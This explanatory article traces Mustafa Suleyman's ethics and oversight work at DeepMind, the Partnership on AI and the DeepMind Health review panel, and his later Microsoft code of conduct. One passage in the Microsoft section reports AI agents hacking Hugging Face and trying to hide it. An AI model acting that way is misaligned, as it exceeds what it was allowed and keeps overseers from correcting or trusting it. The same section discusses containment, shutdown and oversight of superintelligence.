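# Mustafa Suleyman's policy and ethics work at DeepMind and the Partnership on AI, 2014–2019

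## Suleyman's post at DeepMind and his public arguments on AI ethics

Mustafa Suleyman is a British entrepreneur who co-founded the AI company DeepMind and led its work on policy and ethics until 2019. He spent much of that time trying to get outsiders to check what the company was building, and he argued for such checks in talks and essays. Since March 2024 he has been chief executive of Microsoft AI, the division that builds Microsoft's own models and consumer AI products.

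DeepMind started in London in 2010. Its founders were Demis Hassabis, a neuroscientist and former game designer; Shane Legg, a machine-learning researcher; and Suleyman, a childhood friend of Hassabis. They wanted to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that can do most intellectual tasks people can. Google bought the company in January 2014 for a reported £400 million. It was then Google's largest European purchase, according to O'Reilly's *Mustafa Suleyman*, a speaker biography from his DeepMind years.

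Suleyman was chief product officer before the sale and became head of applied AI afterwards. He ran DeepMind Applied, the division that looked for uses for the company's research. Most of the job was getting DeepMind's technology into Google products. In 2016 he led a project that used machine learning to recommend settings for the cooling systems in Google's data centres, which cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40%. The same year he launched DeepMind Health, which built software for Britain's National Health Service.

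Before DeepMind, Suleyman had worked as a human rights policy officer for the mayor of London, Ken Livingstone, and as a conflict-resolution consultant at Reos Partners, a firm he helped to start. That background probably explains why he took on policy and ethics at DeepMind. His co-founders were scientists, and Applied was the part of DeepMind that had to deal with hospitals and other outside bodies. His title at DeepMind never mentioned policy, but his next title, at Google, was vice-president of AI products and AI policy, according to *Mustafa Suleyman*, a short biography from Stanford's AI institute, HAI. Verity Harding, DeepMind's head of policy, handled the daily policy work there. She had advised Nick Clegg when he was Britain's deputy prime minister.

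In a 2023 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career-advice non-profit, Suleyman said he had spent "a huge amount of my time" over ten years trying to build outside oversight into DeepMind's governance. He called the effort painful and said that people with power naturally do not want such oversight.

### What he argued in public, 2015–2018

In June 2015, when alarm about AI was in the news, Suleyman spoke at Bloomberg's AI2015 conference. Elon Musk, who had invested in DeepMind before its sale, had warned in a since-deleted comment that robots could start killing people within five years, and Bill Gates had also voiced concern. Suleyman argued that existential risk, the possibility that AI could destroy humanity, had overshadowed the whole debate and become "a real distraction from the core ethics and safety issues." He said AI would be a hugely powerful tool, but people would direct it and limit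 its capabilities, as they do with washing machines and tractors. According to Business Insider's *Google*, a report on the talk, he also spent several minutes on slides about impending natural disasters, which he thought deserved more concern.

Suleyman makes two separate claims here. The first, that talk of extinction crowds out talk of nearer harms, is plausible, though he would have needed to show that the nearer harms were getting less attention than they otherwise would have. The second, that humans can limit AI as they limit tractors, is much weaker. People who worry about existential risk doubt that humans can keep limiting a system that learns and may come to outperform them. The comparison with tractors does not address that doubt, because tractors do not learn.

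An audience member then asked about the ethics and safety board that Google had agreed to create when it bought DeepMind. Google had never named the board's members and again refused to name them that day. "We will make it public in due course," Suleyman said.

By 2017 Suleyman was criticising the technology industry itself. That November he gave the President's Lecture at the Royal Society of Arts (RSA) in London, under the title *The Technologist's Dilemma*. In its announcement, the RSA (2017) recalled John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that the internet would bring a more humane and fair civilisation, and noted that politicians and commentators no longer thought it had. It asked how an industry that grew up defending individual rights had lost touch with what society needs, and whether any model of governance had ever kept corporations in line with the public good. Suleyman wanted to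 up-end how companies develop and deploy technology, and he wanted companies, governments and civil society to join in holding technologists to account.

Suleyman was already dealing with the question of governance in his work when he gave the lecture. He had helped found the Partnership on AI, a non-profit in which technology companies discuss AI's effects, a year earlier, and DeepMind had opened its own research unit on AI's social effects the month before.

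Two months later, Suleyman (2018) set out his reasoning at more length in *DeepMind’s Mustafa Suleyman*, an essay for the magazine Wired. He predicted that the ethics, safety and social impact of AI would become one of the most pressing fields of study that year. He wrote that AI could reduce inequality, or worsen it if only a few people benefited, and that it could expose human biases or entrench them. He argued that good intentions would not determine which of these happened, because the industry habitually replaces "complex value judgments" with simple metrics that a company can track and optimise.

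His example was the "like" button. The company counts likes because that is easier than understanding what it means to be liked and what that does to a person's confidence. Citizens become resentful later, when they conclude that somebody has traded their interests for commercial gain. This is a better argument than the one about tractors because it identifies a mechanism that operates even when everybody in the company means well.

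The essay's remedy is vaguer than its diagnosis. Suleyman called for new ways of making decisions that would directly include the public, which he described as a radical change for a sector that prefers to solve problems on its own or leave them to others. He did not say how this would work, who would take part, or whether a company would have to obey the result. He praised groups of concerned insiders and researchers, including Tristan Harris's Time Well Spent movement against addictive design, the AI Now group founded by Kate Crawford and Meredith Whittaker, and the Partnership on AI, where he hoped technologists and activists would meet as equals. These groups could study companies or hold discussions with them, which falls short of sharing in their decisions.

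Three days after the Wired essay, the RSA released *Has Technology Lost Society's Trust?*, a seven-minute film that brought the same argument to a wider audience. In it, Suleyman (2018) discussed what technology companies had got wrong and how they might fix it.

Suleyman's September 2018 essay for The Economist, *AI offers a unique opportunity for social progress*, opened with child mortality. Every day, he wrote, 17,000 children survive who would have died a quarter of a century earlier. Meanwhile, inequality had got worse, malnutrition and preventable disease still killed millions, and climate change threatened the poorest most. He argued that AI could help with such problems, but only under the highest ethical standards. The essay explains why he never argued for simply holding the technology back. He thought the world's problems were bad enough that doing without AI would also do harm.

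### Regulation by the state

In the 2023 interview, Suleyman said, "I've long been an advocate of regulation." He wanted the law to require audits of the size of each company's latest model and a framework for dangerous capabilities, such as coaching people to make biological weapons. He also wanted companies to keep their models out of election campaigns altogether. His new company, Inflection AI, had just signed voluntary commitments at the White House, and he thought some of them should become compulsory.

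His record at DeepMind supports the word "long" only in part. The best evidence for it is an open letter that he, Musk and other founders of robotics and AI companies, 116 in all, signed in August 2017. It was addressed to the states that belong to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which governments were about to discuss lethal autonomous weapons. The signatories asked those states to prevent an arms race in such weapons and to protect civilians from their misuse. Only governments can do that, so a voluntary code among companies would not have met the request. In the RSA lecture, he also gave governments a part in holding technologists to account. In the spring of 2018, at the launch of the Bennett Institute for Public Policy in Cambridge, he and the internet entrepreneur Martha Lane Fox discussed how policy-makers should approach AI, as recorded in the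 institute's film *New technology and the future of public policy* (2018).

The Wired essay, however, proposes no law or regulator, though it is his fullest statement of the period on how the industry should change. The bodies he worked on at DeepMind were also voluntary. Companies chose to join the Partnership on AI, and DeepMind appointed its own health reviewers. Even his plan to give DeepMind a legal duty to consider everyone its decisions affect would have relied on company law, which binds a firm to a purpose its owners have chosen. He wanted states to act on weapons in 2017 and saw some role for them elsewhere, but his specific demands in 2023 for legislation on AI companies go well beyond the Wired essay.

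### The 2015 remark and the private effort

Suleyman's comparison of AI to a tractor in the Bloomberg talk fits poorly with the special oversight he sought for it. The founders had made the ethics and safety board a condition of selling to Google, and in 2015 he was also privately pressing Google for oversight of AGI.

Suleyman was worried about AI before his June 2015 talk and kept working on oversight after it, so a change of mind does not explain the talk. In 2011 he attended a conference in Oxford that he remembers as perhaps the first proper gathering on AGI safety, where participants wrote down when they expected AGI to arrive. The condition on DeepMind's sale dates from 2014. In January 2015, he, Hassabis and Legg signed an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, that called for research on keeping AI robust and beneficial.

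Suleyman later explained that he was thinking about his audience. He told 80,000 Hours that talk of superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, was "premature" even in 2015, 2018 and 2020, and that it put off the people he wanted on his side. He said that officials who had barely heard of AGI had heard of the paperclip maximiser, a thought experiment in which an AI told to make paperclips consumes the world to do it, and had concluded that the subject was not for them. Officials were much more receptive to concerns about misuse by hostile groups, especially those working in national security. When the interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that he was playing down the danger of AI systems with goals of their own, Suleyman replied that he had only been talking about "the tactics of talking about these things publicly". He said that the problem itself was critical and needed ten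 times as many people working on it.

Suleyman gave this account eight years after the event, when he was promoting a book on the dangers of AI and had reason to make his past views look consistent. But the evidence for the ethics and safety board does not depend on his memory, because the audience asked about it at the talk.

In 2023 Suleyman still believed some of what he had said in 2015, so tactics don't fully explain his earlier remarks. He did not expect a model to escape and deceive people just because it was larger, and he called that idea a distraction and a kind of anthropomorphism. He thought misuse was the near-term danger and autonomous systems would become a problem about a decade later, though he gave a "nontrivial percentage" to some kind of existential threat within that decade. These views are compatible with finding the public debate silly and wanting a strong board in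 place before AGI arrives.

The difference in audience explains most of the gap, and a sincere and fairly stable belief about timing explains much of the rest. Neither excuses his claim about control. If he thought superintelligence was too far off to be worth discussing at a business conference, he could have said so. Instead, he told the audience that AI was a tool whose limits people set, while he was still trying to get Google to agree to the arrangements that might make this true.

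### His position at Microsoft

Suleyman, who no longer avoids the subject of superintelligence, announced a team to build it under his leadership in *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* (2025), an essay on Microsoft AI's website. He defines "humanist" superintelligence as very capable systems that work on particular problems, mostly within one domain, with real restrictions on their autonomy. He distinguishes containment, or keeping a system secure and under control, from alignment, or making it care enough about people not to harm them. A system that keeps improving itself would need both indefinitely, and he writes that nobody he has met has a reassuring account of how to guarantee this. He also admits that less safe versions of superintelligence may be quicker to build, which creates a competitive problem. He therefore asks companies and governments to coordinate, and says he welcomes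 a discussion of laws.

In an interview a month later, he promised that Microsoft would stop work on any system with "the potential to run away from us" (Bloomberg, *Microsoft Pledges to Create ‘Human Aligned’ Super Intelligence*, 2025). He called this a novel position in the industry.

In September 2026, Microsoft AI released a draft of rules for its own models, the *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* (2026), for six weeks of public comment. Woollacott (2026), in *Microsoft's new code of conduct promises more control over AI development*, reports that the draft's single overriding objective is for humans to keep meaningful control over AI. Models must never resist correction or shutdown by authorised people. Gibson (2026), in *Microsoft sets out humanist AI code*, lists further limits that no user or operator can override, including bans on helping with cyberattacks and on evading human oversight.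 Any AI system to which a model hands work must follow at least the same restrictions. The draft also declares that Microsoft's AI is not conscious and rejects legal personhood for models, which fits Suleyman's long-standing dislike of anthropomorphism.

When Microsoft published the draft, it had not yet used it in training. The company planned a revised version for the end of 2026 to guide the models it develops from 2027. Suleyman linked the urgency to an incident in July 2026, when roughly 700 OpenAI agents hacked the open-source platform Hugging Face and at times tried to hide what they had done. "It is a warning shot," he said in an interview carried in BNN Bloomberg's *Microsoft drafts code of conduct to keep its AI under human control* (2026), and he called on the labs to coordinate.

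Suleyman still sees AI as a subordinate tool and prefers applied systems in fields such as medicine and energy. In 2015 he presented human control of AI as a fact, whereas Microsoft's draft code of conduct ranks controlling superintelligence among "the greatest challenges humanity has ever faced" (quoted in MediaPost's *Microsoft Releases AI Code Of Conduct Draft*, 2026). At DeepMind he also wanted outsiders to have a say over the company, while Microsoft writes the code itself, and its rules apply to the models.

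## The Partnership on AI and Suleyman's part as founding co-chair

The Partnership on AI was the only one of Suleyman's oversight projects that reached beyond Google and its sister companies. Amazon, DeepMind, Facebook, Google, IBM and Microsoft announced it on 28 September 2016 at the New York headquarters of IBM's Watson business. Press reports usually counted five founders, because Google owned DeepMind. Suleyman and Eric Horvitz, who ran Microsoft's research lab in Redmond, would co-chair it "in the interim", according to MediaPost's *Amazon, Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft Announce AI Partnership*.

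In *Announcing the Partnership on AI to Benefit People & Society*, Suleyman (2016) wrote that the group would advance public understanding of AI and develop best practices on the field's hardest ethical questions. He also wanted it to break down barriers between rival companies' AI teams and help people in other fields assess the teams' research and its effects on society. He called for "new models of open collaboration and accountability", but did not say to whom the companies would be accountable or what would happen if they fell short.

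Horvitz and Suleyman, the two co-chairs, also signed a letter to organisations considering joining. They listed the concerns they wanted to work on: whether AI systems were safe, fair and transparent, how AI would affect jobs, and how widely people would share the wealth it created. They gave equal space to the hope of using AI in health, transport, education and science. They promised that the partners would decide what the Partnership did, and that it would be "a place for open critique and reflection."

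In *AI Partnership Launched by Amazon, Facebook, Google, IBM, and Microsoft*, Parloff (2016) thought the companies wanted, at least in part, to calm public fears about AI. Ralf Herbrich, Amazon's director of machine learning, more or less confirmed this at the launch when he spoke of improving "customer trust". A company can want both reassured customers and better ethics, but the two aims conflict when honest research gives customers a reason to worry.

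### Board, members and money

The companies promised at the launch that half of the board would come from outside industry, and they named those directors on 27 January 2017. MacDailyNews' *Apple joins Google, Amazon, IBM, Microsoft in Artificial Intelligence research group* (2017) reprints the statement. The six were:

- Dario Amodei of OpenAI, then a non-profit lab
- Subbarao Kambhampati of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society
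- Deirdre Mulligan of the University of California, Berkeley
- Carol Rose of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU)
- Eric Sears of the MacArthur Foundation
- Jason Furman, an economist at the Peterson Institute

They joined six directors from the companies, and all twelve had equal votes. The board first met on 3 February in San Francisco.

Apple joined on the day of the statement and counts as a founding member. Its staff had worked with the other companies since before the launch and had commented on the group's tenets, a company representative said in TechNewsWorld's *Apple Formally Joins High-Powered AI Partnership*.

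Any company or organisation can apply to become a partner, and the board decides whether to admit it. The by-laws require equal numbers of company and non-profit directors, and Google and DeepMind take turns holding one seat, according to the Partnership on AI's *Transparency and Governance*. Twenty-two organisations joined in May 2017, among them Human Rights Watch, UNICEF, Intel and Sony. On 17 October 2017 the Partnership on AI announced 21 more, including Amnesty International and AI Now, and named its first executive director, Terah Lyons, who had advised the Obama White House on AI policy.

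The Partnership's money came mainly from companies. The founders pledged an undisclosed sum over several years, according to Xconomy's *Tech Giants’ Partnership To Explore Ethics, Societal Impacts of AI*. Every for-profit partner also pays an annual contribution, and foundations give grants. The Partnership treats its main corporate funding as general support, so that a company cannot pay for a particular project and then expect a say in the result. This is a sensible precaution, but it does less to address the broader worry that an organisation may hesitate to offend the companies that provide most of its funding.

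### Working groups and tenets

Lyons told a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives in April 2018 that most of the organisation's work would happen in three working groups (*Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, 2018). The first studied AI's effects on jobs and the economy, the second dealt with AI where mistakes can kill, such as in hospitals and transport, and the third covered fairness, transparency and accountability. Partners chose which groups to join, and each group had two chairs, one from a company and one from a non-profit. More than 120 people from the 50-odd member organisations took part in this first round.

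Members also share eight tenets. They say AI should benefit as many people as possible, its developers should be accountable to a broad range of people, and people should be able to understand how AI systems work. They also promise to oppose uses of AI that would violate international conventions or human rights. That promise could have had some force, because an outsider can compare a company's contracts with a convention, but members only "endeavor to uphold" the tenets, according to the Partnership on AI's *Tenets*. The document assigns nobody to check compliance and sets no penalty for a breach.

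Judging by its published rules, the Partnership could recommend practices to its members but could not require them to adopt any. The rules do more to protect the staff from the companies. Directors approve the overall research plan but do not decide the findings of individual projects, even when a finding would cost a founding company money.

### Suleyman's role and the dates of his posts

Suleyman helped form the Partnership, wrote DeepMind's announcement of it, appeared at the launch and signed the letter to prospective partners. There is little evidence of what he did for it after that. The working groups, the reports and the recruitment of members were the organisation's work, and his name is not attached to any of them. If the rule about directors and findings already applied while he sat on the board, he could not have decided what the reports concluded. In those years he was also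 negotiating with Google over who would control DeepMind.

Suleyman probably served for less time than the title "founding co-chair" suggests. The Partnership on AI's *Frequently Asked Questions* still used the title in 2021, when it directed readers to the letter from "our Founding Co-Chairs", but the title does not show how long he held the post. The post was interim and most likely ended when the first full board took over in February 2017. Suleyman was not on that board. Greg Corrado of Google held the seat that Google and DeepMind shared, although Parloff had reported at the launch that this director would come from DeepMind. Horvitz continued as sole chair, and when he stepped down in 2023 the Partnership on AI (2023) called him its "Founding Board Chair".

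Suleyman later joined the board as an ordinary director. ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society* collects the Partnership's yearly tax returns, which list its directors. Suleyman appears in the lists for 2017 and 2018, with Horvitz as chair in both. The lists don't reliably show when he joined, because the 2017 list includes new directors from Apple and Facebook whom the Partnership did not announce until November 2018, so it seems to show the board at about the time of filing. Suleyman could therefore have taken over from Corrado at any point between February 2017 and late 2018.

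The end of his time on the board is a little clearer. On 26 February 2020, the Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2020) announced that Thore Graepel, a DeepMind researcher who had worked on the Go-playing program AlphaGo, would take Suleyman's seat. Suleyman had been on leave from DeepMind since August 2019 and had moved to Google in December. He may have stopped taking part at either point, or stayed until Graepel replaced him. Moving to Google did not necessarily mean giving up the seat, since DeepMind and Google shared it. The return for 2019 lists Graepel and not Suleyman, but its list probably failed to match the calendar year in the same way.

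Verity Harding, DeepMind's head of policy, was also in the Partnership throughout. The returns for 2017 and 2018 list her as treasurer, and the 2019 return lists her as an officer. She may well have done more of DeepMind's regular work there than Suleyman did, though the returns do not record who did what.

### What it had published by the end of 2019

The Partnership started slowly. By the end of 2018 it had taken in about $17.7 million and spent about $3.8 million, according to its tax returns. In November 2018 it announced joint funding with the US National Science Foundation for research on AI and society. It began to take positions on specific policies more than two years after its founding, according to VentureBeat's *Access Now resigns from Partnership on AI due to lack of change* (2020). For example, it called for governments to create special visas for AI researchers, a policy that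 suited its corporate members.

In 2019, the Partnership published a report on risk-assessment tools in American criminal justice. These programs estimate how likely a defendant is to commit another crime or miss a court date, and judges can consult the scores when deciding whom to hold in jail before trial. The Partnership opposed using algorithms for this purpose. A year earlier, Lyons had warned Congress more generally that a system that learns from biased records can repeat the bias in its recommendations.

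The report's finding was clear, but it seems to have changed little. In 2020 the federal Bureau of Prisons used an algorithm of the kind the Partnership opposed to help decide which prisoners to release early during the pandemic. No member seems to have altered a product because of the report. It mainly addressed courts and lawmakers, so most technology companies could accept it without giving anything up.

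Two other projects from 2019 were closer to the members' daily work. ABOUT ML was an effort to set out how developers should document their machine-learning systems, and SafeLife was a simulated environment for testing whether AI agents could learn to avoid harmful side effects. Companies did not have to use either.

### Were activists on an equal footing?

Formally, technologists and activists met in the Partnership as equals, as Suleyman had said in Wired he hoped they would. Companies and non-profits had the same number of board seats and shared the chairs of the working groups, and by 2020 non-profits made up more than half of the members.

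In practice the companies had advantages. They could send paid staff to meetings. Civil society groups, by contrast, faced "unique challenges" in doing work that was often voluntary, Lyons told Congress, adding that the Partnership was developing a programme to support them. The founding companies also held permanent seats and sent a new person when a director left, whereas the Partnership had to find new non-profit directors. The return for 2018 lists six directors from companies and only three from elsewhere: Rose, Sears and Furman. If that list is complete, the board, which included Suleyman, fell well short of its own rule for a time.

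The best-known complaint came from Access Now, an international group that campaigns for human rights online. It had joined in the hope of helping to "create and enforce accountability mechanisms", as it wrote in *Artificial intelligence: we just became a member of the Partnership on AI*. It resigned about a year later, on 13 October 2020, writing in its letter that civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" in the Partnership. It had enjoyed the conversations but had not found that they changed the attitude of member companies or led them to consult civil society systematically.

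Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition and other biometric technology that enables mass surveillance. The Partnership had published an educational guide to facial recognition but took no position on whether anyone should use it. Amazon and Microsoft, which both had seats on the board, were among the best-known sellers of the technology, while the ACLU and Amnesty International, also members, had led or supported bans. Because the Partnership worked by consensus, it was unlikely to endorse a ban while its members disagreed.

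Lyons told VentureBeat in reply that changing an industry takes time and that the Partnership had been running programmes for only two years. She said it chose its positions case by case, based on where it could have the most effect. As evidence of progress, she said Facebook and Microsoft had taken part in a deepfake detection contest that the Partnership oversaw. She also said its work on fairness had influenced how some companies handled such problems internally, but declined to name the companies.

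This is a weak reply to the main charge. A large company gives up very little by entering a contest, and nobody outside can check a change at a company that Lyons would not name. Amazon and Microsoft did pause sales of facial recognition to American police in June 2020, but the protests at the time, the largest in the country's history, explain the timing better than anything the Partnership had done.

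Still, Access Now was one of more than a hundred members, and part of its disagreement was about policy. It wanted bans, and would have been unhappy in any forum where the sellers had half the votes. The ACLU and Amnesty wanted similar bans and were still members when Access Now left. Its accusation that companies did not regularly consult civil society matters more for Suleyman's hope, because a meeting of equals should have produced at least that. Lyons gave no example of regular consultation in response.

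### The Partnership in 2025 and 2026

The Partnership has continued after the departure of all its original leaders. Lyons left in January 2021, and Rebecca Finlay, who had joined the board alongside Graepel, took over and later became chief executive. In 2024 the Partnership reported 126 partner organisations in 16 countries. Wired UK's *A global group is building a masterplan to make AI fair* (2019) gave the figures for September 2019 as 89 partners in 13 countries. The Partnership's income in 2024 was about $9 million, less than in 2018.

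Much of the Partnership's recent work is guidance. In April 2025 it published advice for developers on how to involve the public in their work, and it started a project to help large organisations adopt AI responsibly. That October it added ten partners and set up a council of outside experts, partly to support its independence. It formed a European steering committee in December.

Google DeepMind still has a director on the Partnership on AI's board: Helen King, its vice-president of responsibility, who joined in 2025. In 2026 the Partnership appointed Jatin Aythora, the BBC's head of research and development, as chair. The previous chairs were Horvitz of Microsoft and Jerremy Holland of Apple, so Aythora is the first from outside the founding companies. In May 2026 the Partnership received $500,000 from Humanity AI, a group of philanthropic funders (Partnership on AI, 2026).

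## The health review panel and the ethics research unit at DeepMind

Suleyman shared control of the Partnership on AI with rival companies and outside directors. He had more control over DeepMind Health, which he launched in February 2016 to work with the National Health Service (NHS). He picked nine outsiders to examine its work, gave them a budget and let them publish what they found, but they had no power to stop a project.

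### Streams and the patient records

DeepMind Health's main product was Streams, a phone app for doctors and nurses. It was first used to detect acute kidney injury, sudden kidney damage that affects 13–18% of people admitted to hospital and can kill them. Patients have few symptoms at first, so doctors rely on blood tests that show a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Staff had to find time to check for results, which could delay treatment by hours or days. Streams instead sent alerts to their phones. It generated them with a standard NHS formula and used no AI.

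Doctors at the Royal Free London NHS Foundation Trust, which runs hospitals in north London, approached DeepMind, and the two began working together in July 2015. That September the trust signed an agreement with Google UK Limited, not with DeepMind, according to Inside Privacy's *UK hospital DeepMind trial failed to comply with UK data protection law*. In October and November the trust transferred five years of identifiable records on about 1.6 million patients. DeepMind used them to test Streams before any doctor relied on it.

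New Scientist revealed the extent of the transfer in April 2016. Hospitals may normally share records without asking patients when the recipient is helping to treat them, known as direct care, because patients can be assumed to agree. But most of these patients had no kidney injury, and DeepMind was testing an app. In a letter leaked in May 2017, Fiona Caldicott, the official who advised the NHS on patient confidentiality, told the trust that such testing did not count as direct care. By then DeepMind and the trust had replaced the agreement with a clearer one, which DeepMind signed in its own name.

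On 3 July 2017 the Information Commissioner, Elizabeth Denham, ruled that the Royal Free had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act. Among other shortcomings, the trust had not adequately told patients that it would use their data in the test, according to the statement in Wired-Gov's *Royal Free* (2017). Denham required the trust to sign an undertaking to change its practices but did not fine it. A fine would have required a failure likely to cause substantial damage or distress, and in *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) the law firm A&O Shearman doubted that this failure qualified.

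The law distinguishes a data controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, from a data processor, which follows the controller's instructions. Denham ruled against the trust because she treated the Royal Free as the controller and DeepMind as its processor. Some coverage missed this. For example, Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that the regulator had found DeepMind's own handling of the data unlawful. Denham's classification is open to argument. Julia Powles, a legal scholar, and Hal Hodson, who had broken the New Scientist story, argued in a 2017 article that DeepMind had enough say over the project to look like a controller.

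DeepMind accepted some blame anyway. On the day of the ruling, it said it had "underestimated the complexity of the NHS and of the rules around patient data". It also said it had thought of Streams as a tool for clinicians and had neglected its accountability to patients and the public, adding, "We got that wrong and we need to do better."

In 2018 the law firm Linklaters audited the Royal Free's use of Streams and considered it lawful, with some improvements needed. The audit did not overturn Denham's ruling on the earlier tests. A former patient, Andrew Prismall, later sued Google and DeepMind on behalf of all 1.6 million patients. The High Court dismissed the claim in 2023, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2024, largely because the patients' circumstances differed too much for one person to represent them all.

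### Who the reviewers were and what they could do

Suleyman probably did not set up the Independent Review Panel in response to the scandal, though this is not certain. King (2018) wrote in *DeepMind Health Response to Independent Reviewers' Report 2018* that DeepMind Health had the panel from its launch in February 2016, two months before the New Scientist story. The Science Media Centre, a British press office for scientists, says DeepMind asked people to join in June, two months after the story. Both could be right if DeepMind announced the panel first and filled it later. The panel also gave February as the date of its announcement, and Suleyman had wanted outside scrutiny since the sale to Google.

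The first nine members were:

- Julian Huppert, a former Liberal Democrat MP, who chaired the panel
- Mike Bracken, who had run the British government's digital service
- Martin Bromiley, a pilot and patient-safety campaigner
- Elisabeth Buggins, a former chair of NHS bodies
- Eileen Burbidge, a venture capitalist
- Richard Horton, editor of the medical journal The Lancet
- Donal O'Donoghue, a kidney specialist
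- Matthew Taylor, chief executive of the RSA, where Suleyman later lectured
- John Tooke, a former president of the Academy of Medical Sciences

Suleyman wrote in a foreword to the panel's first report that he had wanted people who could be angry and critical and would "yell at us", and that he had not known any of the members beforehand. The DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017) gave a slightly different account, saying that none had worked with him and many had not met him.

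Panel members signed a short pledge instead of a secrecy agreement, although Suleyman admitted that DeepMind's lawyers "took a little more convincing". They could talk to the press whenever they liked, read unredacted contracts and hire experts without DeepMind's approval. Their only duty was to publish a report every year. The members were unpaid, but DeepMind gave the panel £50,000 for its first year and covered the overspend when it used £59,315. Hetan Shah, who ran the Royal Statistical Society, praised the arrangement and urged other companies that handle sensitive data to follow it.

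The panel's weak point was that Suleyman chose the people who would judge his own division. The panel called this an "ad hoc method of selection" and asked for a better one. Under the rules it agreed with DeepMind in 2018, the chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members together, but DeepMind's head of applied AI, the post Suleyman held, would make the final decision. Members would receive £6,157 a year and give DeepMind at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report. The panel itself had asked for the pay because its workload had grown, and a small fee was unlikely to buy anyone's silence, so the pay was easier to defend than Suleyman's final say over appointments.

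### The reports of 2017 and 2018

The panel published its first report two days after Denham's ruling. The report was favourable on the points where DeepMind had most to fear. A security firm hired by the panel found 11 weaknesses in DeepMind's systems, ten of them minor and one of medium severity. A lawyer at the firm Mills & Reeve concluded that DeepMind had acted only as a data processor, and found no evidence that it had breached its contracts or patients' confidence.

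That legal opinion also narrowed what the panel was willing to discuss. The panel had no role in reviewing the Royal Free, so it treated any unlawful use of records in testing as a matter for the trust and declined to comment further. The public learned more from the commissioner than from the panel about the event that had made DeepMind Health notorious.

The panel's criticisms mostly concerned trust and practicality. It said DeepMind had done too little to answer the fear that Google would get patients' data, although it saw no sign that DeepMind had shared any. Outside doctors thought DeepMind had not always understood how hard it is to introduce a new system in a hospital. DeepMind had developed Streams among enthusiasts at the Royal Free, where a dedicated team responded to alerts, and the panel worried about what would happen when DeepMind took the app to hospitals without such a team.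 The experts also found smaller problems, such as clinicians being unable to use the app's screen in surgical gloves.

Quartz reported that, despite their access, the reviewers did not seem entirely sure how DeepMind applied AI to health data. Their confusion is partly excusable, because Streams used no AI while separate research projects on eye scans and radiotherapy did. Still, explaining that difference to the public was one of the more useful things the panel could have done.

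In *Independent Reviewers release first annual report on DeepMind Health*, Suleyman and King (2017) thanked the panel for its honesty, and DeepMind acted on much of the advice. It dealt with the security weaknesses, published more hospital contracts and added a warning to Streams for when a phone lost signal. It also did much more to consult patients. In its second report, in June 2018, the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) said this area had changed most, but complained that DeepMind's group of patient advisers lacked diversity and that paying them in shop vouchers disadvantaged the poorest.

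In its second report, the panel drew up 12 principles for health technology companies, including protecting privacy, taking only reasonable profits and promoting competition. DeepMind agreed to let the panel judge it against them every year. The panel also pressed DeepMind to explain how it planned to make money. It thought the public would suspect a hidden plan to sell data if the company stayed quiet, though the panel itself did not suspect one.

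DeepMind Health had made promises that went beyond what the law required. In the most important passage of its report, the panel asked whether Alphabet, the parent company of Google and DeepMind, or a new head of DeepMind Health could cancel them. It urged DeepMind to find ways to make its commitments survive a change of leadership or an order from its owners. It also questioned the promise on DeepMind's website that patient data "will never be connected to Google accounts or services", because a breast-screening project was due to use Google's cloud storage. The panel had no security objection to this, but it could see why some people would think DeepMind was already breaking that promise.

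### The move to Google

On 13 November 2018, DeepMind announced that the Streams team would join Google Health, a new division under the American health executive David Feinberg. DeepMind said that Google could take the app to many more hospitals. It also closed the panel, saying that a body built for a British unit was unlikely to suit a global business. Three new reviewers had only recently been appointed. The panel never carried out the next yearly check against its 12 principles.

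Each hospital trust had to decide whether to move its contract. Most, including the Royal Free, had agreed by the time the team completed the transfer in September 2019, but Yeovil District Hospital had not. In 2021 Google announced that it would shut down Streams.

Powles and other critics thought DeepMind had broken a promise. DeepMind had repeatedly said it would keep identifiable health data apart from Google, and now the people and software handling that data were moving into Google. DeepMind replied that the hospitals still controlled the records and that Google could not use them for anything else without permission.

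The promise may have been kept literally, because nobody has shown that Google linked a patient's record to a Google account. But DeepMind had used the promise to reassure people who were uneasy about Google itself. When critics raised the subject in July 2017, a spokeswoman insisted to Digital Health News that DeepMind had "always been clear" about it (*DeepMind Health told to change its public perception*, 2017). The critics are right that patients could reasonably have taken this to mean that they were dealing with DeepMind and that Google would stay out, even if the contracts allowed the move.

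Sebastian Mallaby, who published a history of DeepMind in 2026, takes a less flattering view of the panel. He thinks the reviewers criticised DeepMind to prove their independence. Because DeepMind had chosen and funded them, they would have found it hard to persuade anyone with praise, and they wrote in 2017 that they would have failed if people saw them as "uncritical cheerleaders". This motive may explain some of the tone, such as their repeated line that "good enough" was not good enough for a company so close to Google.

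It explains the substance of the panel's work less well. Reviewers who mainly wanted to look tough could easily have criticized DeepMind over the 1.6 million records, but the panel published a legal opinion that cleared the company on that issue. Whatever its motives, the panel also identified the weakness in the arrangement, giving a specific warning about Alphabet that the events of November bore out.

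The warning also applied to the panel, which existed because DeepMind wanted it and which Google had no obligation to keep. Suleyman had given outsiders real access but no power over the company. They could only embarrass DeepMind, and they lost that ability when the company closed the panel.

### DeepMind Ethics and Society

While the panel was checking the health work, DeepMind launched DeepMind Ethics and Society on 3 October 2017 to study the effects of AI more generally. Verity Harding and Sean Legassick led the unit. *Why we launched DeepMind Ethics & Society* (Legassick and Harding, 2017) gave it two aims: to help technologists put ethics into practice, and to help society anticipate and direct what AI does. Its premise was that AI should stay under "meaningful human control" and serve socially beneficial purposes. Legassick and Harding cited outside work on racism in criminal justice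 algorithms as the kind of research they admired, and planned both to do their own studies and to fund other people's.

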